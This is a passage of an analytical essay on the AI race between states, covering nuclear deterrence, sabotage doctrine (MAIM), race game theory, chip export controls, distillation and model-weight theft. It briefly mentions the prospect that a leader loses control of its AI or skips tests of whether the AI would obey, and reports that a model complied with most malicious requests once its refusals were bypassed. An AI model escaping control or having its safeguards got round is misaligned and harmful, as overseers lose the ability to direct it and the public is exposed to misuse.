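Pimpale thinks AI could change this by making defence cheap. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender goes bankrupt first. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender could afford to keep up. The leader could then station tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

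The figures do not quite support the conclusion. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, which would bring the interceptor down only to $1 million, the same as the missile. The price in his example requires a hundredfold cut. Even a tenfold cut looks hard to achieve. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, production takes 31% to 51% of spending, and the rest goes on research, development and administration. If AI did all of that other work for free, total costs would fall two- or threefold. To cut them further, AI would have to make production much cheaper. Pimpale argues that it could, since research and testing account for most of the price of many components. For example, a device that satellites use to work out which way they are pointing can cost over $100,000 but contain parts worth only a few thousand.

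Decoys, too, often cost less than the extra interceptors they use up. Most interceptors in orbit would be over the wrong part of the Earth when the missiles took off. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop bombs delivered in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that is supposed to cross oceans by itself. Fearon suggests that a desperate country could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities in advance, as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before attacking its airfields.

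### Whether countermeasures would come in time

The best reply to Fearon is that governments may adapt too slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that they generally take a very long time to modify their strategic weapons. If AI sped up science enough, a rival could find new weaknesses in those weapons faster than a government could fix the old ones. The paper still concludes that constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, at the risk of a destabilising arms race. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, is more pessimistic. It argues that nuclear weapons would protect a country without comparable AI only for a while, because the country would strengthen them too slowly and eventually lose its power.

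Whether rivals could respond in time depends on the countermeasure. A new class of submarine takes decades to develop, but a country can put up netting, build dummy trucks or send more submarines to sea within months. The leader's satellites, drones and interceptors would take years to build and launch, and rivals could see many of them going up. A six-month lead would be too short for all this, but ten years might be enough if the leader also had enough factories to build the systems.

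Fearon also writes that he doesn't know what anyone could do if an AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control a country's nuclear weapons, though he considers such mind control fanciful. Rendall and colleagues object that he discounts superintelligence partly because it is hard to conceive of, which doesn't make it improbable. They are right that nobody can rule out an unknown weapon, but the same is true of an unknown defence, so their objection increases the uncertainty without making a successful first strike likely.

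### Which premises are weakest

The most doubtful claim is that the leader could defeat a rival's nuclear forces. Several very difficult operations would have to succeed at the same time, without a rehearsal, against an enemy with many cheap ways to disrupt them. If the claim is false, the leader could still dominate countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor an ally willing to use them. Those countries make up a large part of the world and have good reason to worry about the race, but the leader would not gain power over China, Russia or the United States.

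Turning better AI into weapons quickly is the next most doubtful step, except in cyber operations. A small lead could grow into a large one, but only if progress were much faster than anyone has measured so far, such as a doubling time of one month instead of the recent 3.6 months. The automation of AI research has the best evidence, though its timing is uncertain.

Doubts about whether the leader would keep control of its AI differ from the other doubts, because a loss of control would not make its rivals safe. Those who expect the leader to dominate believe developers will find a way to control superintelligence in time, and the evidence on that comes from the behaviour of AI systems, not from military history. The five premises also work against one another, because a leader with only a few months to act would have a strong reason to cut short the tests that might show whether its AI would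 obey.

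## Deterrence, sabotage and preventive attack

A country could start a war because it expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage by 2028 or 2030, even if no country would ever have gained one. Mitre thought beliefs about AGI could become as important as the technology. Mueller argues in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that these beliefs matter more for stability than the real rate of progress.

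### Why an expected date can lead to an attack

A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. (In a pre-emptive attack, by contrast, the state thinks its enemy is about to strike and tries to strike first.) Fearon's 1995 theory of bargaining covers this case too. Suppose that state B expects A's future AI to lower B's chance of winning a war from q today to q′. As before, c(A) and c(B) are the costs of war as shares of what is at stake. If B fights now, it can expect q − c(B). If it waits, the best deal it can later get from A is worth q′ + c(A), because A would rather fight than concede more. So B gains by attacking now if

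q − q′ > c(A) + c(B)

A could promise to be generous later, but B could not hold a much stronger A to the promise. If war would do each side damage worth 10% of what is at stake, B would attack when it expected its chance of winning to fall from 50% to 20%, because that 30-point drop exceeds the combined damage of 20 points. If B thought there was only an even chance of that drop, its expected loss would be 15 points and it would wait.

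When a developer says what year it expects to build AI that surpasses humans at all tasks, a rival government has a deadline for deciding whether to stop it. As the date gets closer, the government learns more about whether the system will work but has less time to act. A company that names an early year to impress investors may therefore also make a foreign government think it has less time.

A nuclear war would do both sides more harm than losing almost anything they could be disputing, so the inequality hardly ever holds for nuclear war. It is much more likely to hold for a secret cyberattack that the attacker expects to bring little harm on itself, which is why so much of the debate is about sabotage.

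Even governments that want only to be safe can frighten each other in this way. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe and prompt them to respond. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. This is true of AI, because the same model can be used for defence or attack, and a data centre looks the same from above whatever it is running.

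Contributors to the same volume disagree about which part of the race is most dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks it is the long period before AGI, when each side can only guess at the other's progress, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks the problem is speed, because rivals in a hurry neglect safety and security. He also warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Kreps's remedy requires both speed and openness, but racing governments have strong reasons to move fast and keep their progress secret.

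### The Manhattan Project proposal as a rival might read it

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall et al.). The Commission used "AGI" to mean systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the AI industry its highest priority rating for supplies.

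An American supporter could see all this as insurance against China getting there first. A Chinese analyst would notice that the original Manhattan Project built a weapon in secret, and that the United States used it three weeks after the first test. The analyst could also cite Donald Trump, who called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" in the foreword to his July 2025 AI policy and declared in 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

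Other evidence suggests the opposite, but a rival might discount it. The Commission can only advise. Trump's 2025 policy did not mention AGI, and Dean Ball, who helped write it, said most people in the administration thought the idea of an intelligence explosion was overblown, according to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025). An analyst in Beijing can't be sure that such doubts are sincere or that the next president will share them. American analysts have similar difficulty judging the intent of Tang Jie's letter to Zhipu's staff, which reads like a declaration of a race if one ignores the share sale two days earlier.

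### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a state's rivals to respond to a bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. No state would dare to make such a bid, because it would expect the others to sabotage it before it succeeded. The threats escalate in steps, so that a state can begin quietly and give its rival time to back down.

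| Step | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a laboratory's internal results | Spies misjudge what the system can do |
| Covert sabotage | Spoiling a training run | The developer restarts from a saved copy |
| Open cyberattack | Damaging chips or power supplies | The victim disconnects, repairs and retaliates |
| Physical strike | Missiles against data centres | The victim treats it as the start of a war |
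| Wider hostilities | Attacks on targets unrelated to AI | Nuclear escalation |

Deterrence can keep the peace only if each side can see what the other is building, can damage it, and knows roughly what the other will not tolerate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to explain their escalation ladders to one another in advance, put data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people, and open them to some form of inspection.

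Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the physical conditions for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already exist. The largest data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most laboratories have poor security, and powerful states could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. They liken MAIM more to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme than to nuclear retaliation, because the attacker acts before the dangerous system exists.

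### Whether anyone could see the red line

Hendrycks has proposed that the red line, the act that triggers a response, should be thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. In *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), David Abecassis thinks this line is too late, because little may separate automated research from a decisive weapon. He also thinks it is too blurred, because automation arrives gradually and a developer can approach the line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

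Events since then have strengthened this objection. Alibaba's self-improvement experiment fits the literal definition of autonomous AI research, but it used one model rather than thousands and produced modest gains. OpenAI's agents already work more hours than its research staff, but people still choose the goals. A government would have trouble identifying when either company crossed the line.

A state threatening sabotage would also have trouble measuring how much a rival's AI progress had sped up. Even METR, after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, could give only a wide range for the speedup there. A foreign intelligence service would have to match that estimate from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes poor visibility its central objection to MAIM. Inspections would help, but Abecassis finds the argument for them circular, because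 the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspection, but without inspection nobody knows when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work even when red lines are vague. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. They also cite projections in which automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for a rival to notice. But their comparison with infrastructure is weaker than it looks, because a blackout is obvious even if the threshold for retaliation is vague, while a rival's progress in AI research is hard to see.

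### Sabotage that only delays

Damaging a training run sets developers back, but they save copies as they go and can return to the last good one. Hardware is also hard to destroy. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that broke Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. AI chips sit in many places under different owners, and a victim can limit the damage by turning off the power. In the exercises Abecassis has seen, in which people play the American and Chinese governments, both sides constantly sabotage each other but continue developing AI more slowly.

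Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a related difficulty, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives up its AI programme to avoid sabotage loses the programme, which is roughly what sabotage would have cost it. It might as well carry on and hope. Let V be the value it puts on succeeding, K the cost of trying, and s the chance that sabotage stops it. Trying is worthwhile if

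(1 − s) · V > K

If sabotage works 90% of the time, a state will still try to build superintelligence if it values success at more than ten times the cost. If sabotage works 99% of the time, the threshold rises to a hundred times the cost. Leaders who believed that superintelligence would decide their country's survival could easily value it that highly. To deter them, a rival would have to threaten punishment beyond the loss of the programme, such as attacks on other parts of the economy, which Abecassis considers much more likely to escalate.

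Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping anyone permanently. The threat could push a rival towards slower methods that alarm others less, and make it divert money from research to protection. If the rival hardened its data centres and refused all talks, its intentions would at least be clear.

Delay may also be worth more than the critics think. If the follower is six months behind, setting the leader back six months erases the lead. But the leader can also set the follower back, and a long exchange of sabotage is not the stable deterrence that the name MAIM suggests.

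### Whether threats could deter the saboteur

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) lists seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, and concludes that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) lacks some of them and may lack the rest. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, visible on its way and easy to trace. The victim's weapons will probably survive it, and a retaliatory strike will probably succeed. Warheads do not launch themselves, whereas a state might lose control of an advanced AI. Both sides also understood the nuclear situation, but few governments have heard of MAIM.

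They also doubt that a threat to sabotage would be believable. The victim could threaten to retaliate, and they read America's 2018 nuclear policy as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Most governments also still regard training an AI as normal business, whereas they would consider a missile strike on a data centre an outrage.

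Hendrycks and Khoja object that this applies the wrong test. Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation, but a saboteur acts first and so needs neither weapons that survive an attack nor proof of who attacked. Sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody learns who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments grasp the stakes. They regard sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total dominance, whereas Rehman and colleagues had called the threat of it "unilateral and coercive".

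Anonymity protects a saboteur from retaliation for a single attack, but it fits badly with an escalation ladder whose lower steps are supposed to warn the victim. A developer whose training run fails for no apparent reason doesn't know that Beijing or Washington meant it as a warning, and may just restart the run. If the saboteur admits responsibility, the warning is clear, but the victim knows whom to punish.

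Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, accept its critics' point that a secretive race could lead to attacks based on bad intelligence, but they blame the race, not MAIM. They may well be right that states would attempt sabotage with or without a doctrine. If so, MAIM's practical value depends on whether governments can agree on warnings and inspections before they need them.

### Preventive attack between nuclear powers

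States have mostly used force against weapons programmes when the target couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, but didn't. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless. They think a visible intelligence explosion in a rival's AI could be an exception, since the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

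RAND has studied the problem extensively. Rendall and colleagues base their doubts partly on a 2025 working paper on preventive attack by RAND's Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. Mueller cites the same paper on a different danger, that a state with AGI might attack others to keep its lead. In an article in summer 2025, Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues described six ways AI could cause a major war and concluded that it probably wouldn't.

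Mueller argues that such a war would happen only if AI made leaders more interested in using force and deterrence then failed. The fear that Aschenbrenner and others describe could make leaders more interested in force without causing deterrence to fail. Large wars between great powers are comparatively easy to deter because everyone can see the harm they would do. Small, deniable attacks are harder to deter, and they can grow into a large war if the victim discovers them.

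He sorts the possible defences into three groups. A country can protect its AI industry with better security and spare capacity, but it has to pay for these in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever is left unprotected. A low chance of success also will not discourage an attack that costs almost nothing. A country can instead threaten retaliation, which is cheaper if it already has strong armed forces but only works if it can identify the attacker. Or it can reassure its rival, for example by sharing technology or deliberately leaving its data centres vulnerable.

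Some of these measures conflict. Protecting a data centre makes it harder to destroy, which leaves rivals less reassured. In deciding where to build, a government also has to choose between making attacks less deadly and making them less likely. MAIM's supporters want data centres far from cities so that a strike would be less likely to start a war, but Mueller observes that putting them near civilians would make a threat to retaliate more believable.

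Other measures, such as spare capacity and a better ability to trace cyberattacks, threaten nobody and are useful under almost any strategy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) builds a policy around such measures. The United States would make its AI industry resilient and prepare to counter new AI weapons as they appeared, without trying to win the race or restrict it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes adding mutual restraint and assurances.

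Mueller's easiest advice to follow is that the leader in the race should avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for its armed forces. He admits that the government is heard less on this than the companies, which benefit from exaggeration.

### Taiwan

China claims Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. In Intelligence Rising, a game that TIME watched in Paris in 2025, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator said the odds of a Chinese invasion had risen. That result is evidence of what the game's designers believe, since they wrote the rules, and they concede that the game is a flawed tool for prediction.

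As long as the United States and China can both buy Taiwan's best chips, both would suffer if a war destroyed the factories. If export controls keep those chips from China, the loss would fall mostly on the United States and its partners. China would then have less to lose from a war over Taiwan, and might even see the damage as a way to narrow the American lead in AI.

Timing weakens this motive, however. Destroying a factory doesn't affect the chips it has already shipped. If Beijing expected superhuman AI within a year, an attack on Taiwan would come too late to stop it, and if it expected the AI in ten years, both sides would have time to build factories elsewhere. The danger is greatest for dates in between, such as 2030. An invasion would also be an extremely damaging way for China to slow AI down, so the race seems more likely to add to China's other reasons for wanting Taiwan than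 to start a war by itself.

Fearon worries that better targeting with AI could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion. But he guesses that AI would favour the defender once both sides had the technology, because an invader has to cross open ground or water where sensors can find it. Mueller notes that if a war over Taiwan began for reasons other than AI, either power might still attack the other's AI industry.

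### A race between two states

Game theory can show why two states might race even if both would prefer not to. Suppose each can race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. If either races, there is also a chance d of a disaster worth 0 to everyone, so all the payoffs except those for mutual restraint are multiplied by (1 − d).

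| | Other holds back | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 × (1 − d) |
| Race | 4 × (1 − d) | 2 × (1 − d) |

If the other state is racing, racing is always better, because the disaster threatens both states either way and 2 is more than 1. If the other state is holding back, racing is better only when 4(1 − d) is more than 3, which means d is below 0.25.

Below that level, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, both end up worse off than if they had held back. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the nuclear arms race as an example. If weapons cost 1 to build and a state that alone has them can take 2 from the other, both states build them and end up in a stand-off, each 1 worse off than if neither had built them.

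Above 0.25, mutual restraint becomes stable, since neither state gains by breaking it. But mutual racing is stable as well, so everything depends on trust. A state should hold back only if it puts the chance that the other will do so above

(1 − d) / 3d

| Chance of disaster, d | Payoff to each if both race | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | No amount is enough |
| 30% | 1.4 | 78% |
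| 40% | 1.2 | 50% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 33% |

The two governments may also disagree about d, the probability of disaster. Suppose Washington puts it at 10% and Beijing at 40%. Washington will race whatever happens. Beijing, knowing this, will race too, even though it thinks disaster is four times as likely, so one government's low estimate is enough to start the race.

The rule of always answering racing with racing assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. If the chance of disaster were 20% with one racer and 70% with two, joining the race would be worth 0.6 and holding back 0.8. But holding back is better only if the second racer adds a great deal of danger, in this example by raising the chance of disaster from 20% to more than 60%.

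*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reaches a similar result with a different model. Two identical countries choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will build AGI, and their choices affect which one. When the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk of hurrying, both tend to hurry. When the perceived risk exceeds the benefit, they may still hurry, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that both countries have the same information and see the same risks, so it leaves out the case where only one of them is optimistic about the risks. It also leaves out the option of a world without AGI.

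*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which each team chooses how careful to be, rather than whether to race, and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. More rivals and more hostility between them can increase the danger. More surprisingly, so can information about rivals' progress, because a team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. This result complicates the case for more transparency made by Kreps and the supporters of MAIM. It might be safer for inspectors to report only whether a rival is keeping an agreement, and not how close the race is.

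Valuing a disaster at 0 is a mild assumption, because that is only a little worse than losing the race. If a disaster were worth −16 and d were 20%, each state would get −1.6 if both raced, but a state that held back alone would get −2.4. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models a race of this kind, in which failure does far more harm than losing the money invested. Under standard investment theory, it is better to wait when the outcome is so uncertain, but waiting loses its appeal if a rival may move first.

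"The Manhattan Trap", by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a race to superintelligence would raise the risks of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy, as summarised in Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*. The war risk follows from the racers' own premise that the winner could dominate everyone else. If that is true, rivals would have a strong reason to attack before the leader finished. In the game above, this means the prize for racing alone cannot grow without d growing too. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would bring dominance can reject this argument, but also has much less reason to race.

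## Chips, copying, theft and tampering

The value of winning such a race depends on how long the winner stays ahead. A follower can try to catch up by building up its own compute, training on the leader's outputs, downloading models that others give away, or stealing the leader's model. An enemy can also alter a model without taking it, which could do more harm than theft.

### How the chip controls work

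Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has restricted China's access to the most powerful AI chips and to the machines that make them. An exporter needs a licence if a chip exceeds certain performance limits and is going to China, or to a company with its headquarters there. The rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, including the most advanced chips made in Taiwan.

American governments have loosened the controls as well as tightened them. In January 2025 Joe Biden's administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world and covered some model weights. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, according to a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The withdrawal also removed the export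 category for model weights.

Trump also let Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, sell China the H200, an older but still powerful chip. Nvidia sent the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff (Technopolis News, 2026, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*). By July 2026 only a "very small quantity" had reached China, an American official told Congress (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). This was partly because Beijing approved imports case by case. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and Tencent could each buy up to about 100,000 of the chips under their American licences, but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

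Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in a single quarter. On November 17 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the chips, and it left Chinese data centres out of its next forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

### Renting and smuggling

A company in Beijing can train a model on chips in Malaysia. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way. Until November 2026, American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 in January to extend the law to remote use, but the Senate had not passed the bill.

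The Commerce Department acted on its own on November 16. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence for chips that it knows will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, unless the buyer is American. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

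"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. Frontier training runs use tens of thousands of chips, and the limit applies to the combined total of data centres that work together, so a Chinese developer could hardly train a leading model below it. But the rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos, which ByteDance and Alibaba run on a huge scale. An inspector would need to know what the chips were computing, because a company can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a model.

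Some chips enter China illegally. Anthropic notes that federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. If a server with eight top chips costs about $300,000, those servers would contain around 67,000 chips.

The inquiry that has drawn the most political attention is into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers sent on to Malaysia.

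Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, and the board reinstated him within two weeks. On December 3 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that Nvidia had complied with the law. He also said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Lutnick's department of restricting sales to Megaspeed too late.

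As of early December, hardly anyone disputes that chips were smuggled, but it is still unclear who organised the smuggling, how many chips got through, and whether Megaspeed took part.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* is the fullest argument by a developer that how long the American lead lasts depends on chips. In its first scenario, the United States tightens the controls, stops Chinese companies from copying its models and speeds up its own use of AI. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China doesn't match that year's best models until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world uses American AI, and democracies write the rules for it.

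In the second scenario, Washington leaves the gaps open or relaxes the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and China compensates by deploying them faster. Its military hackers get into critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba build cheap data centres across the poorer parts of the world, using older Chinese chips that China can spare because its own developers have American ones.

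Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to an analysis of the two companies' plans that Anthropic cites. Another study estimates that if the United States tightened the controls, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The 12-to-24-month lead also depends on tightening them. In May 2026, Anthropic put the actual lead at "at least several months".

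These numbers measure different things. Huawei is not China's only chipmaker, Nvidia sells to customers around the world, and neither percentage includes the American chips that Chinese companies already own or rent. On the American side, Google and Amazon also make large numbers of their own chips.

The elevenfold advantage and the predicted lead are consistent. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the chips developers can afford grow 3.75-fold a year, and that effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, grows about elevenfold. An elevenfold advantage is worth about 12 months of progress if both sides' algorithms keep improving at that rate, and about 22 months if only the chips do. Both figures depend on each country using the same share of its chips for its biggest training runs. A Chinese government that gathered its chips into one project could get much closer to the frontier,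 but it would have few left to run the resulting AI.

Chinese models are closer to American ones than the difference in chips would suggest, which is a problem for the argument. Anthropic attributes this to smuggling, rented chips and copying, and wants the government to stop all three. If good engineering explains more of it than Anthropic thinks, stopping them would gain the United States less than a year or two. Anthropic replies that engineering also depends on compute, because researchers with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms.

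Anthropic would benefit from nearly everything the paper recommends. It competes with Chinese developers for customers, needs enormous numbers of chips, and sells the models that it wants Congress to protect from copying and help American companies export. Its best evidence comes from people without that interest. Executives of leading Chinese developers have named the shortage of chips as a main constraint, and one at a Chinese cloud company called the effect of getting the restricted chips "huge, really huge". (Then again, a company that has fallen behind may like to blame a shortage.)

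### Whether the controls backfire

Nvidia's interest is the opposite of Anthropic's. Huang told Patel in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". Critics of the controls argue that Chinese chipmakers need customers to improve, and that Washington has given them those customers by keeping Nvidia out. James reports that Chinese-made chips had already taken much of the market by the time the H200 arrived.

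Anthropic answers that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began. It says China still cannot get the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, or make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. The Chinese cloud executive also dismissed the idea that imports would slow self-sufficiency. Beijing's limits on purchases of a better chip suggest that it is less sure.

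How much this matters depends on when superhuman AI arrives. If Huawei makes 2% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027 and, helped by its captive market, doubles that percentage every year, it would catch up in about 2033. If the decisive years are 2027 to 2030, the export controls will have worked even if they created a strong rival afterwards. If superhuman AI arrives in 2040, the United States may have given up its influence over Chinese chips for a lead that ended too soon. People who doubt the developers' dates therefore have less reason to support the controls than people who believe them.

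The other criticism is that the controls provoke the race they are meant to help the United States win. China's Commerce Ministry already accuses the United States of seeking a monopoly on computing power. Anthropic's first scenario describes an "overwhelming AI advantage" that deters aggression, and the Chinese government may see such an advantage as something it has to prevent.

Anthropic thinks a large American lead would make safety talks with China more productive and spare American companies the pressure to release models before testing them properly. *Racing to the Precipice* gives some support to the second point, since its model predicts that close rivals take fewer precautions. But a large lead could also make the side that is behind desperate enough to try sabotage.

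### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and built 10,750 training examples for a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Distillation cannot copy everything a model can do, and it still requires chips and a decent starting model. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that the practice had spread from universities into ordinary industry (AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In an earlier review of more than 80 papers and patents, Reuters found that military researchers were also training models on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

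In September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and the Shanghai developer StepFun of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". According to their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the six companies took billions of tokens, or fragments of text, in breach of the American companies' terms of use and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy.

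Billions of tokens is a small amount for AI training. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion is less than 0.1% of that. The outputs are valuable for their quality, since a model can learn more about reasoning from a few thousand worked solutions to hard problems than from a vast number of ordinary web pages.

The agencies published little of their evidence, and part of the advisory is hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It lists the models they say DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. An error here would not clear DeepSeek, but the discrepancy is a reason to want more evidence from the agencies.

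China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. In *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (People's Daily Online, 2026), a spokesperson describes distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, says American firms have distilled many Chinese models, and threatens countermeasures. The comparison with American firms is only partly fair, because Chinese developers publish many of their models for others to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use theirs to train competing models.

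The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. American companies could test the official's claim by blocking distillation and seeing whether Chinese models still keep pace.

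A company can distil only models it can query, so distillation works better for keeping up with a rival than for overtaking it. But the delay can be very short. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and by September the agencies were accusing Moonshot of having trained its Kimi K3 on a significant amount of Fable 5's output. A developer could protect its best model by using it only internally, but it would then earn nothing from customers for that model. If AI research becomes mostly automated, developers might accept that loss, and outsiders would then know even less about who was ahead.

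### Open weights

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a developer that releases one gives up any lead it had in that model and cannot undo the release. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, and some models are released with weak ones. In an American government test that Anthropic cites, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, compared with 8% for American models.

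Publishing models can still make sense for a country with few chips. Foreign developers improve the models and foreign companies come to rely on them, while the country gives up an advantage that might not have lasted long. A country that is ahead loses more by publishing, unless it keeps a better model private.

### Theft of model weights

Stealing the weights gives a follower the whole model, even if the leader has never released it, and spares the follower the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) puts the reported cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million, whereas running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Besides chips, the thief needs only some knowledge of the model's architecture, which it may be possible to infer from the weights.

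The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, which makes them harder to steal, and most employees don't need to read them directly. Sending a terabyte out of a building takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. If the owner capped the outgoing connection at 1 megabit per second, it would take three months, and a better model might exist by then.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from frontier AI companies, and defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop.

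| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading states' cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |
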